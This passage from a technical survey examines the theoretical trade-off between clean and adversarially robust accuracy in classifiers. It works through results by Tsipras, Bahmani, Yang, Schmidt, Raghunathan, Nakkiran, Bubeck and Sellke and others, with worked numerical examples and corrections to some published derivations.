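The trade-off also depends on the norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the most robust linear classifier shrinks each feature's average by ε and ignores any feature whose average is no larger than ε. Suppose that two equally common classes differ in one feature with an average of ±1 and 100 features with averages of ±0.2, all with a standard deviation of 1, and that ε is 0.2. The Bayes-optimal classifier uses all 101 features and has 98.7% clean accuracy and 64.0% robust accuracy. The most robust linear classifier uses only the strong feature and has 84.1% clean accuracy and 78.8% robust accuracy. The mechanism described by Tsipras and colleagues therefore also produces a trade-off in balanced Gaussian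 data.

The loss of clean accuracy depends on ε. In the 80:20 case, it falls from 2.5 points at ε = 0.5 to about 0.05 points at ε = 0.1. This is because a small change in ε moves the threshold roughly in proportion, and the clean error hardly changes when the threshold moves near the point that minimizes that error.

Morris and colleagues prove a similar result for a much wider range of two-class distributions. They bound the distance between the regions that the Bayes-optimal classifier and the most robust classifier assign to a class. This distance is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if the boundary may have corners. They assume that the data have continuous densities and that, near the boundary, the difference between the two labels' probabilities grows at a steady rate with distance from it. The stripes don't meet these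 assumptions because their labels switch abruptly, and neither does the first example, because its strong feature takes only two values.

For images, the guarantee may not rule anything out. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and multiplying that by the usual ε of 8/255 gives about 96. Since no two images differ by more than 1 in any pixel value, the remaining factor would have to be very small for the bound to exclude anything.

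### Does the attacker change the true class?

In all these examples the attacker changes the true class, if that means the more probable label for the altered input. A Bayes-optimal classifier always gives the more probable label, so an attacker can change its answer only by moving the input to where another label is more probable, or to where no data occur. The attackers above never leave the region where data occur, so their successful attacks on the Bayes-optimal classifier all use what Liu calls relevant perturbations.

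This makes the trade-off on the stripes seem to result from the definition. The example of Tsipras and colleagues is harder to dismiss. With p = 0.95 and η = 3/√d, the weak features of a typical attacked input favour the wrong class by odds of about 66 million to one, while the strong feature favours the right class by only 19 to one. A classifier that knew the distribution would therefore have good reason to change its answer. But a person who perceived only the strong feature would notice no change in the input, and would think the classifier's new answer was a mistake.

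Tsipras and colleagues think something similar may happen with real images. One objection is that people seem to be both accurate and robust, so a classifier that is both should exist. They reply that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because part of the models' clean accuracy comes from patterns that people ignore and that an imperceptible change can reverse. The theorem does not settle whether image datasets resemble the example, which is an empirical question.

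### A bound for every distribution

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, makes almost no assumptions about the data. For classification, the central result is that every classifier satisfies

clean error + robust error ≥ share of inputs whose predicted label the attacker can change

If an attacker can change the predicted label of an input, the predictions before and after the attack cannot both be right.

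The same argument works for other measures of error. Bahmani requires of the loss ℓ(prediction, label) that there are two non-negative functions A and B, both zero when their two arguments are equal, such that

ℓ(u, v) + ℓ(u′, v′) + A(v, v′) ≥ B(u, u′)

along with the same inequality with the roles of predictions and labels exchanged. Roughly, if two predictions are far apart while their labels are the same, at least one of them must have a large loss. Squared error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a common loss for predicted probabilities) and the plain count of mistakes all qualify. For squared error, with ℓ = (u − v)²/2, the result is

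R(f) + R_ε(f) ≥ ⅙ · average over X of ( maximum over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of (f(X + Δ) − f(X))² )

where R is the ordinary average loss of a predictor f and R_ε its average loss under attack.

Bahmani gives a second lower bound, the probability that two independent labels for the same input disagree. In classification this bound adds little, because it is at most twice the error of the Bayes-optimal classifier, and both terms are already at least as large as that error.

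Such a bound applies to each predictor separately and does not by itself establish a trade-off. It rules out predictors that are accurate, robust and unstable all at once, but it allows predictors that are accurate and stable. A trade-off follows only if every predictor with nearly the best clean accuracy is unstable, which depends on the distribution or the family of predictors under consideration. This condition holds for the stripes but fails when the classes are far apart compared with ε.

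Bahmani also derives a condition that a distribution must meet before a predictor can do well on both measures. For squared error, let C be the largest value, over all predictors f in the family, of

3 · (variance of f(X)) / average over X of ( maximum over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of (f(X + Δ) − f(X))² )

So C is large if some predictor varies a lot across the whole distribution but little within ε of a typical input. Every predictor in the family then satisfies

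C · R_ε(f) + (C + 1) · R(f) ≥ ⅙ · (variance of Y)

The published theorem omits the first C, but Bahmani's proof produces it. Without that C, the inequality fails for noiseless linear data when ε is small.

A predictor must vary with its input to follow the labels. If C is small, no predictor in the family can vary enough to do this without also changing sharply near typical inputs, so either its ordinary loss or its loss under attack must be large.

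Bahmani works through linear regression, where the label is a weighted sum of the features, with weight vector θ, plus noise of standard deviation σ. If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of size up to ε greatly reduces accuracy once ε is much larger than σ/‖θ‖₂, unless the noise is large compared with the signal. This makes sense because an attacker can shift the true weighted sum by ε‖θ‖₂, which exceeds σ when ε is above σ/‖θ‖₂.

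For ℓ∞ perturbations, Bahmani concludes that the tolerable ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of features d grows. This step appears to be mistaken. It uses the largest possible value of ‖θ‖₂²/‖θ‖₁², where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Bahmani gives this as 1/d, which is the smallest value. The largest is 1, which occurs when the label depends on a single feature. Adding irrelevant features doesn't make such a label easier to attack. The 1/√d rule holds if the label depends equally on all the features, as with the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues.

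### The theorems apply to Bayesian networks too

Tsipras and colleagues' cap, the limit on the stripes and the two-class Gaussian result hold for every function from inputs to labels, including a BNN's posterior predictive mean, whatever the prior and whether HMC or VI produced the posterior. Dobriban and colleagues stress that their trade-off does not depend on the training method, the computing power, the number of examples or the class of models.

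Drawing new weights for every prediction wouldn't avoid the trade-off on the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, since their proof uses only the probability of each answer. Gradient masking wouldn't protect the model either, because the attacker subtracts the same amount from every weak feature without using the model.

On this distribution, good Bayesian inference would even reduce robust accuracy. An ordinary posterior gives more probability to weights that fit the unaltered training data well. With enough data and a network able to represent the true probabilities, its averaged prediction should approach the Bayes-optimal classifier. For η = 3/√d and p = 0.95, this classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 99.87%, so the cap limits its robust accuracy to about 2.6%. A robust posterior, computed from the worst-case loss, might instead give more weight to the strong feature, which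 would lower clean accuracy to about 95% and raise robust accuracy to about the same level.

Results about restricted families do not carry over in this way. The theorem about support vector machines covers only linear classifiers, and the optimal rules for three Gaussian classes and for ℓ∞ budgets are likewise the best only within a simple family. A BNN could in principle have higher robust accuracy than the best member of such a family, but it still couldn't both match the Bayes-optimal classifier on clean accuracy and be the most robust classifier.

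The theorems rule out the claim that Bayesian averaging removes the trade-off for all data, so any proof that BNNs avoid it must assume something about the data that these distributions violate. The theorems don't prove a trade-off for photographs, and a BNN that was both accurate and robust on handwritten digits would not contradict them. Bahmani warns against generalizing from data models like these, since most of them have a simple, often linear, best predictor.

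## Conditions under which one classifier can be both accurate and robust

In the examples with a proven trade-off, the attacker can move inputs of one class to places where another class is more probable. This may not be possible with photographs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between images with different labels and found them large compared with the changes an attacker is usually allowed to make. They concluded that the trade-off in image classification comes from the training methods and isn't inherent in the data.

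### A classifier built from distances

Yang and colleagues call a data distribution r-separated if inputs with different labels always lie at least 2r apart. For such a distribution, they construct a classifier with no clean or robust errors. It assigns each new input to the class with the nearest possible member.

An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves it by ε, each distance changes by at most ε, so the input is at most ε from its own class and at least 2r − ε from any other. Its own class is therefore still the nearest whenever ε is below r. The scores are also smooth, because a small move changes each distance only slightly.

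To see whether real images with different labels are separated, Yang and colleagues searched four datasets for the differently labeled pairs that were closest in the ℓ∞ norm. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains images from some of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Twice the budget (2ε) | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image |
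|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is more than 2ε, though SVHN comes closest to the limit, with a distance of 0.094 against a 2ε of 0.062. MNIST would also meet this condition at its more customary budget of 0.3, and Restricted ImageNet at 4/255. For SVHN, Yang and colleagues first had to remove three of the 73,257 training images, including a picture that appears twice with different labels. Restricted ImageNet has a few such cases too.

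### The lowest robust error on a sample

A minimum distance is a crude measure, since one mislabelled duplicate reduces it to zero. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, instead calculate the lowest robust error that any classifier could have on two equally common classes. If two inputs with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, the attacker can move both to the same point, and the classifier must get at least one of them wrong. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore match the inputs of one class with those of the other so that as few pairs as possible are more than 2ε apart. This is a problem in optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the least cost. They prove that

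lowest robust error = ½ · (1 − C)

where C is the share of pairs in the best matching that are still more than 2ε apart. If there are 2,000 images in each class and at most 100 pairs can be within 2ε, C is 0.95 and the lowest robust error is 2.5%.

They applied this to 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 (cats and horses for CIFAR-10). Under the ℓ∞ norm, the classes were so far apart that the bound was of little interest. Under the ℓ2 norm, the bound rose with the budget, but the error of adversarially trained networks exceeded it. This excess error grew with the budget and was especially large on CIFAR-10, even though its classes were the furthest apart. Above an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 no longer converged. So something other than the distance between classes was limiting the networks on these samples.

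### What a sample leaves open

The theorem about separated classes covers every possible input, but the measurements cover only sampled inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close pairs from different classes must at least be rare, since the test sets contain none.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a sample can be well separated even when its distribution is not. With 10,000 weak features, η = 0.1, p = 0.95 and ε = 0.2, no classifier has more than 95% robust accuracy on the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. But in a sample of 25,000 inputs from each class, the closest pair with different labels would be about 4.4 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, eleven times 2ε. With so many independent features, two inputs nearly always differ a lot in at least one of them. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that this distribution is not separated, but they would not have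 found this with their measurement.

Bhagoji and colleagues' bound would be zero on the same sample, although the lowest robust error for the distribution is 5%. A bound calculated from a sample is too low on average, because it assumes a classifier fitted to exactly those inputs. Pixels in photographs are far from independent, so photographs may well be separated even though these inputs are not, but the measured distances are not enough to establish that separation.

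Zhang and Sun (2024) argue in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that the classes in CIFAR-10 overlap because some pictures have no certain label, such as one that looks like a cat but may show the back of a dog. They spread each input evenly over its ε-neighbourhood and estimate how much the classes then overlap. From this they derive an upper limit of 67.49% on certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which someone can prove that no allowed perturbation causes an error. The best certified method had reached 62.84% by 2023.

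Classes more than 2ε apart would still not overlap after this spreading, so Zhang and Sun disagree with Yang and colleagues about the distribution itself. Since the images in the dataset are separated, the overlap must come from how Zhang and Sun estimate the distribution around them. Their limit, which they describe as independent of the classification algorithm, is also hard to reconcile with the leading RobustBench network's 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 under the strongest attack tried. If the limit applies at that budget or a smaller one, either attacks have missed adversarial examples for at least 6% of the images, or the estimated overlap is too large.

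Even if the classes were separated across all possible photographs, nobody could build the distance classifier, because it needs every possible member of each class. Using only the training images gives the ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, but a test image may be as far from the training images of its own class as from those of other classes. Networks have a similar difficulty. In tests by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network had 93% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 44% on the test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies the problem as learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

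### Inputs generated from a few hidden variables

Classes that overlap can also be free of the trade-off. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi prove this for inputs that have many features but depend on only a few hidden variables. They compute the d observed features x, such as pixels, from k hidden variables z:

x = φ(Wz)

The matrix W maps the hidden variables z to the features, and φ is an increasing function applied to each feature. In the Gaussian version, z has mean μ for one class and −μ for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

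The Bayes-optimal classifier works out z from x and then classifies z. For an ℓp budget with p of at least 2, its boundary error vanishes as d grows, provided that

ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p) / σ_min(W) → 0

Here σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W stretches any direction among the hidden variables. When it is large, a sizeable change in x corresponds to a tiny change in z, so an attack has little effect.

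Some clean error remains. If the classes are equally common and μ has length 1, the hidden classes overlap and no classifier has more than 84% clean accuracy. In the limit, the Bayes-optimal classifier also has 84% robust accuracy, so it is the best on both measures.

Suppose each feature has a standard deviation of 1 within a class and W stretches all hidden directions equally. Then σ_min(W) is √(d/k), and an ℓ2 attacker is harmless if ε is small compared with √(d/k). Javanmard and Mehrabi cite estimates of about 14 hidden dimensions for MNIST, which has 784 pixels, and about 35 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 pixel values. These estimates would make √(d/k) about 7.5 for MNIST and 9.4 for CIFAR-10.

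The result is much less helpful for ℓ∞ attacks, which can change every feature by ε. The Euclidean length of the change can then reach ε√d, which grows with d as fast as the signal does. In the same example, the condition is now that ε√k must be small, and adding pixels no longer helps. With 35 hidden dimensions, ε would have to be well below a sixth of a feature's standard deviation.

A low-dimensional source does not make every classifier robust. Javanmard and Mehrabi describe a classifier that uses a single feature and whose boundary error stays above a fixed positive amount however large d becomes. They also prove that when φ leaves its input unchanged, adversarial training of a linear classifier makes the boundary error vanish without knowing W. Adversarial training removes weights in directions where the data never vary, which help only the attacker. This theorem covers only the boundary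 error, so the trained classifier could still have lower clean accuracy than the best one.

### When the most accurate classifier is itself robust

The robustness of the Bayes-optimal classifier depends on the shape of the classes as well as the distance between them. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same spread, one classifier is optimal at every perturbation budget if the allowed perturbations form the same shape as the spread of the data. Two round, balanced classes therefore show no trade-off under an ℓ2 budget, but they can show one under an ℓ∞ budget, which allows a cube of perturbations around each point.

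*A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2020) models more realistic classes, each a mixture of flat clouds that extend along a few directions and have only slight noise in all the others. If the clouds of both classes have the same extent and the same very small noise, the Bayes-optimal classifier picks the class of the nearest cloud. It withstands almost any perturbation shorter than half the distance between the classes, however many features there are. Yang and colleagues obtain the same guarantee for their distance classifier.

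The guarantee fails if one class is much thinner than the other in some direction. Suppose two equally common classes differ only in the spread of a single feature, which has mean zero in both but a standard deviation of 0.01 in the thin class and 1 in the broad class. The Bayes-optimal classifier labels inputs within about 0.03 of zero as thin and has 98.7% clean accuracy. An attacker who can shift the feature by up to 0.05 can push every thin input out of this range, which leaves a robust accuracy of 47%. A classifier that labels inputs within 0.08 of zero as thin has 94.7% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy of 96.8% is only about two points lower than the optimum.

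Richardson and Weiss also used their model to test trained networks. They fitted mixtures of flat clouds to MNIST and to CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and drew new images from them to make 15 two-class datasets. For these datasets they could calculate the Bayes-optimal classifier, whose clean accuracy was close to 100%. They measured the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations that an attack needed. For male and female faces, the average was 3.3 when the noise was equal, and the altered faces looked clearly different. When Richardson and Weiss added a much noisier cloud to each class, the average fell to 0.9, a change that is almost invisible.

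Convolutional networks, the usual type for images, became accurate but vulnerable on all 15 datasets with equal noise. On smiling and unsmiling faces, fooling the network took an average change of 0.86, compared with 3.14 for the Bayes-optimal classifier. Larger networks and up to a million training images made no significant difference. Fooling a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which judges an input by its distance from selected training examples, took an average change of 2.23 on the same data. The training method TRADES produced a robust network at only one setting, and that network was significantly less accurate on unaltered images than the Bayes-optimal classifier.

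These experiments are good evidence that training can create a trade-off where the data contain none. However, a better attack might find shorter perturbations, especially against the support vector machine. Richardson and Weiss also designed the datasets to have equal noise, which real photographs may not have. On pairs of real CIFAR-10 classes, the support vector machine again withstood larger perturbations than the network, but its clean accuracy was 7% lower on average.

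### How far a small budget moves the boundary

If the data meet none of these conditions, the trade-off may still be small. Morris and colleagues bound the distance between the decision boundaries of the Bayes-optimal and the most robust classifier, and the bound is proportional to ε when the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth. They consider the point where the most robust classifier departs furthest from the Bayes-optimal one. If that point were much more than ε from the Bayes-optimal boundary, the other label would be clearly more probable all around it. Changing the classifier's label in a ball around the point would then lower the robust error, which is impossible because the most robust classifier already minimizes it.

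Morris and colleagues call this distance "geometric accuracy". Under their assumptions it limits an error rate, though it isn't one itself. Near the Bayes-optimal boundary the two labels are almost equally probable, and the difference between their probabilities grows at most in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The most robust classifier gives the less probable label only in a strip whose width is proportional to ε, and giving that label at a point in the strip raises the probability of error there by an amount at most proportional to ε. Within any bounded region, the loss of clean accuracy is therefore at most proportional to ε² for small ε. If the boundary has corners, the strip may be as wide as √ε and the loss is at most proportional to ε.

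An earlier result by two of the same mathematicians bounded the distance by a multiple of ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. This bound is nearly useless when d is large. With ten features and ε = 0.01, the factor is 0.68, compared with 0.01 in the new theorem. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* also gives examples in which the two boundaries are close together.

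Morris and colleagues prove a version for finite data, but it requires enough examples to fill the input space densely. In the smooth case, the number of examples must exceed roughly 1/ε^(2d), which is 10²⁰ for ten features and ε = 0.1. Both versions also assume that the classifier minimizes robust error exactly and can take any shape. Adversarial training of a network guarantees neither, so the boundary it produces may move much further.

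### Changing what counts as robust

Changing the definition of a robust error can also remove the trade-off. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) counts a perturbation only if a reference classifier, which may be a person, still gives the altered input its original label. If the reference is Bayes-optimal, any classifier that minimizes a weighted sum of clean error and the new robust error is also Bayes-optimal, so there is no trade-off. On the alternating stripes, the classifier that labels every stripe correctly is fully robust under this definition, which is arguably the right result.

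This definition excludes the attack in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, because the attack makes the other class more probable. A classifier that averages the weak features therefore counts as robust, even if people cannot perceive the attack. The attack would count if the reference were a person who perceives only the strong feature. But that person is right only 95% of the time, which isn't Bayes-optimal, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

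*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* also concludes that ordinary training is enough for robustness if there is only one Bayes-optimal classifier. This condition is unlikely to hold for photographs, because classifiers that differ only on inputs that lie between photographs are equally accurate.

Pang and colleagues proposed a similar change in 2022 for models that output probabilities. They require the output at an altered input to match the true class probabilities there, whereas the usual requirement is that the output stay constant near the original input. A model that outputs the true probabilities therefore has no robust error. The change gives up the same protection as before, because the model's answer may change after an imperceptible perturbation if the true probabilities have changed. The new requirement is also hard to check, since nobody knows the true probabilities for an altered photograph.

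Robey (2024) devotes a chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* to probabilistic robustness, a compromise between average and worst-case performance that tolerates errors on a small share of the allowed perturbations. This criterion also removes the trade-off in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. Random changes of up to 0.2 almost cancel out in the average of 10,000 weak features, so a classifier that uses this average is right on nearly all inputs, with or without the changes. An attacker who chooses the changes can still fool it nearly every time.

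The protection lost can be very large when there are many features. Suppose that the decision boundary near a CIFAR-10 image is flat and that the perturbations are spread evenly over an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. In 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation points almost entirely along the boundary. If the definition tolerates errors on 1% of perturbations, the image therefore counts as robust if the boundary is more than about ε/24 away, whereas ordinary robustness requires a distance of ε. This may be enough against sensor noise, but an attacker needs to find only one perturbation that causes an error.

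## How limited data and limited model size create a trade-off

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a learner has to find it using a finite training set and a model of finite size. Either limit can create a trade-off that isn't inherent in the data distribution.

### Robust accuracy can need more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two equally common Gaussian classes with d features, centred at θ and −θ. Within each class, a typical feature has a mean of about ±1 and a standard deviation of σ = c · d^(1/4), where c is a small constant.

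One training example is enough for at least 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example x by its label y and uses the result, y · x, as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over many features. The useful part of a new input's score adds up to about d, while the random part is only about c² · d.

Under attack the noise doesn't cancel. As with the logistic regression of Goodfellow and colleagues, the damage grows with the number of features. A typical weight is about σ in size, so the score can fall by about ε · σ · d, which may exceed the useful part. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the attack becomes harmless once n is large compared with ε²σ². This gives the rate that Schmidt and colleagues prove. For ε up to ¼, the number of examples needed for robustness lies between

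c₁ · ε²√d / log d and c₂ · ε²√d

unless ε is so tiny that one example is enough.

The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm. To prove it, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ at random from a standard normal distribution and show that with fewer examples than the limit, the expected robust accuracy is barely above 50%. Even a Bayesian model that knows this prior can't avoid the limit. After n examples, its posterior mean for a feature is typically about √n/σ in size. If ε is larger than the size of every feature's posterior mean, the attacker can subtract these means from the inputs of one class and add them to those of the other, which makes the two classes look identical to the model.

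The difference in the number of training examples needed can be small in absolute terms. With 10,000 features, σ = 5, ε = 0.25 and feature averages of exactly ±1, training on one example gives over 99.9% clean accuracy but only about 47% robust accuracy. Training on four examples raises robust accuracy above 99.9% too.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the data distribution. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is +1 or −1, similar to the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1.

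These theorems explain why robust accuracy may be low after training on a small dataset, but not why robust training would make clean accuracy worse.

### Correctly labelled examples can raise clean error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation for that in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. They study linear regression without label noise, where the true predictor makes no errors on clean or adversarially perturbed inputs. There are fewer examples than weights, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the learner picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length.

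Their example has three features, and the numbers here are one possible choice. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), so the label is x₁ + x₃. The features are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and the variance is 1 for x₁ and 10 for x₂. An attacker may add c(1, 1, −1) to an input for any c between −1 and 1, which leaves the label x₁ + x₃ unchanged. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. Adversarial training adds perturbed copies such as (1, 1, 0), also with label 1.

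| Training | Fitted weights | Clean squared error | Robust squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3.60 |
| With perturbed copies | (½, ½, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| With perturbed copies and unlabelled data | (10/11, 1/11, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The learner can correctly infer from the perturbed copies that the first two weights add up to 1, but not how to divide the 1 between them. The smallest weights with that sum are ½ and ½. The first weight therefore improves from 0 to ½, but the second, which was correct at 0, also becomes ½. Because x₂ varies so much, the mistake in its weight raises the clean error by more than the improvement in the first weight lowers it. If x₁ has a variance of 1, the clean error rises whenever the variance of x₂ is above 3.

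Raghunathan and colleagues derive the change for any number of features. Let v be the part of the true weights that the learner gains from the added examples, w the part that remains unknown, and Σ the covariance matrix of the inputs. Then

clean error before − clean error after = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

In the example, v is (½, ½, 0) and w is (½, −½, 0). The first term is 2.75 and the second is −4.5, so the clean error rises by 1.75. The second term is zero if the examples determine every weight, or if all features are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The trade-off therefore disappears with enough labelled examples, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments the loss of clean accuracy shrank as the training set grew.

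Averaging over a posterior would not help here. The smallest weights that fit noiseless data are also the posterior mean of Bayesian linear regression with the same Gaussian prior for every weight, so the Bayesian prediction has the same errors. A prior that made smaller weights more likely on features with more variance would have given the third row of the table. The trouble in this example comes from a preference for certain weights that doesn't match the data, which a Bayesian model can also have.

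Unlabelled inputs help because they show how much each feature varies. Robust self-training, which others had proposed to increase robustness, first trains an ordinary model and uses it to label the unlabelled inputs. It then trains a second model robustly on all the inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues show that, in the linear case with unlimited unlabelled data, this method in effect considers only weights that fit the labelled data and never change their prediction under an allowed perturbation. Among these, it chooses the weights whose predictions are closest on average to the ordinary model's.

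The true weights meet both conditions. Since the conditions are linear and the distance is an average squared difference, Pythagoras' theorem applies:

distance(ordinary, true) = distance(ordinary, new) + distance(new, true)

The left side is the ordinary model's clean error and the last term is the new model's, so the new error can't be larger. In the example, the equation is 1 = 10/11 + 1/11. The new model's robust error equals its clean error because no allowed perturbation changes its predictions. This result holds even when the ordinary model's labels are inaccurate, and in the example they have a squared error of 1. But the proof assumes noiseless labels, a linear true function and perturbations that never change the correct answer.

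### When more data widens the gap

More data doesn't always shrink the difference between robust and ordinary models. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) study Gaussian classes whose features have averages of ±μ. They use a linear loss, equal to the model's score for the wrong class, and limit the size of each weight to W. If the perturbation size ε is below μ, the difference in clean loss first grows with the number of examples, then shrinks to zero. If ε is above μ, the difference keeps growing as examples are added.

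*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) uses the same setting to derive three regimes for the robust model's own clean loss. When ε is small, more data lowers the loss. When ε is at least μ, more data eventually raises it. When ε is slightly below μ, the loss falls, rises and falls again as data is added.

Both proofs use a formula for the adversarially trained weights that appears to be wrong. If u is a feature's average over the training examples, with the sign reversed for one class, the formula is

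weight = W · sign(u − ε · sign(u))

When u is smaller than ε, this rule gives the feature a weight with the wrong sign. For u = 0.5, ε = 1 and W = 1, the weight is −1 and the worst-case training loss is 1.5, whereas a weight of 0 would give a loss of 0. The correct rule gives the weight the same sign as u when |u| > ε and sets it to zero otherwise.

The correct rule halves every gap in Chen and colleagues' theorem but doesn't change the points at which the gaps grow and shrink. It also removes Min and colleagues' middle regime, because the robust model's clean loss now falls with every added example whenever ε is below μ. The table shows the average score for the right class, which is at most 1. It uses the correct rule for a single feature with μ = 1, a standard deviation of 2 and W = 1.

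| Training examples | Ordinary model | Robust model, ε = 0.9 | Robust model, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 |

At ε = 0.9 both models improve with more data, but the ordinary one improves faster at first. The robust model needs many more examples because it can use the feature reliably only once the data show that the average of 1 exceeds 0.9, rather than just 0. At ε = 1.5 the attack is larger than the average, so the robust model uses the feature only when a small sample makes the average look larger than it is. More data corrects this error, which had helped the model's accuracy.

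Min and colleagues also prove a theorem that doesn't depend on the formula and instead counts mistakes. The inputs lie in N columns, each with one positive point at height μ and one negative point at height −μ, and the classifier is a boundary whose height can vary by column. The learner leaves the boundary at height 0 in columns where it has seen no examples, which classifies both points correctly. If ε is above 2μ, protecting a positive example means lowering the boundary below the negative point in the same column, which is then misclassified. Every newly seen column therefore adds a mistake. With 100 columns, the expected clean error is about 5% after 10 examples and 32% after 100, and it approaches 50% as the number of examples grows.

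In both cases where more data keeps hurting, the attacker is very strong. It can push a Gaussian class's centre past the midpoint between the classes, or move a point in a column beyond the position of its opposite. These are relevant perturbations in Liu's sense, and the trade-off remains even with unlimited data. If the usual budgets for photographs are as small compared with the distance between classes as Yang and colleagues measured, the case with ε below μ is more applicable, and the gap eventually closes. How soon it closes is somewhat uncertain, because in simulations by Min and colleagues with a threshold classifier, a loss that counts mistakes, and classes centred at ±1, the clean error rose before it fell as the training set grew, for ε between 0.7 and 1.

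### Models that are too simple to be robust

Even with unlimited data, the choice of model can create a trade-off. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example with d features. Each feature independently equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. The attacker can change each feature by ½.

With 40,000 features, adding them all up gives a clean accuracy above 99.99%. The sum is typically about 800 in the right direction, though, and the attacker can shift it by 20,000. A classifier that rounds every feature to +1 or −1 before adding has the same clean accuracy and loses nothing under attack. The distribution therefore has no trade-off, but linear classifiers do. One that uses a single feature has 51% clean and robust accuracy. Adding up three features raises clean accuracy to 51.5% and lowers robust accuracy to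 13%. For all classifiers that add up some subset of the features, Nakkiran proves that

robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

for some constant γ, so robust accuracy approaches zero as clean accuracy approaches 100%.

Rounding is a small addition to a linear classifier, but Nakkiran's other construction shows that robustness can require a far larger one. Each input is a string of random bits and one extra number. The label is a function of the bits so complicated that any algorithm needs time exponential in the number of bits to guess it noticeably better than chance. The extra number reveals the label, but an attacker can erase it with a change of ε. A classifier can therefore be accurate by reading only that number, but it has to compute the function to be robust.

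Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature. A more realistic version would need only a function too hard for networks of a given size, so that a larger network could be both accurate and robust while smaller ones had to trade one for the other. The proof shows that this can happen, but not whether it does for photographs. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) points out that a more intricate boundary need not require a family of classifiers with a higher VC dimension, a common statistical measure of flexibility. In a small experiment in the same paper, trained networks learned simpler boundaries than robustness required, and a nearest-neighbour classifier was much more robust.

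### Parameters needed for a smooth fit

A much more general result about model size comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a model's output and the Euclidean length of the change in its input. A model with Lipschitz constant L can change its output by at most L · ε under an ℓ2 budget of ε. For n training examples in d dimensions and a model with p parameters, they prove that fitting the labels to a fixed margin below the noise level requires

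L ≥ about √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. A constant L therefore takes about n · d parameters, while n are roughly enough to fit the data without any smoothness.

The theorem has three assumptions. The model's output must depend smoothly on its parameters, whose size may grow only polynomially with n and d. The labels must contain some noise. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. High-dimensional Gaussians and points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.

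The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L is close to its average on nearly all inputs, so the chance that it fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For a fair chance that at least one of them fits all the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which is the law rearranged.

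The law is also close to the best possible. If the training points are well separated, a model can place a small smooth bump of the right height on each of them. Each bump takes d numbers for its position and one for its height, so n bumps take n(d + 1) numbers.

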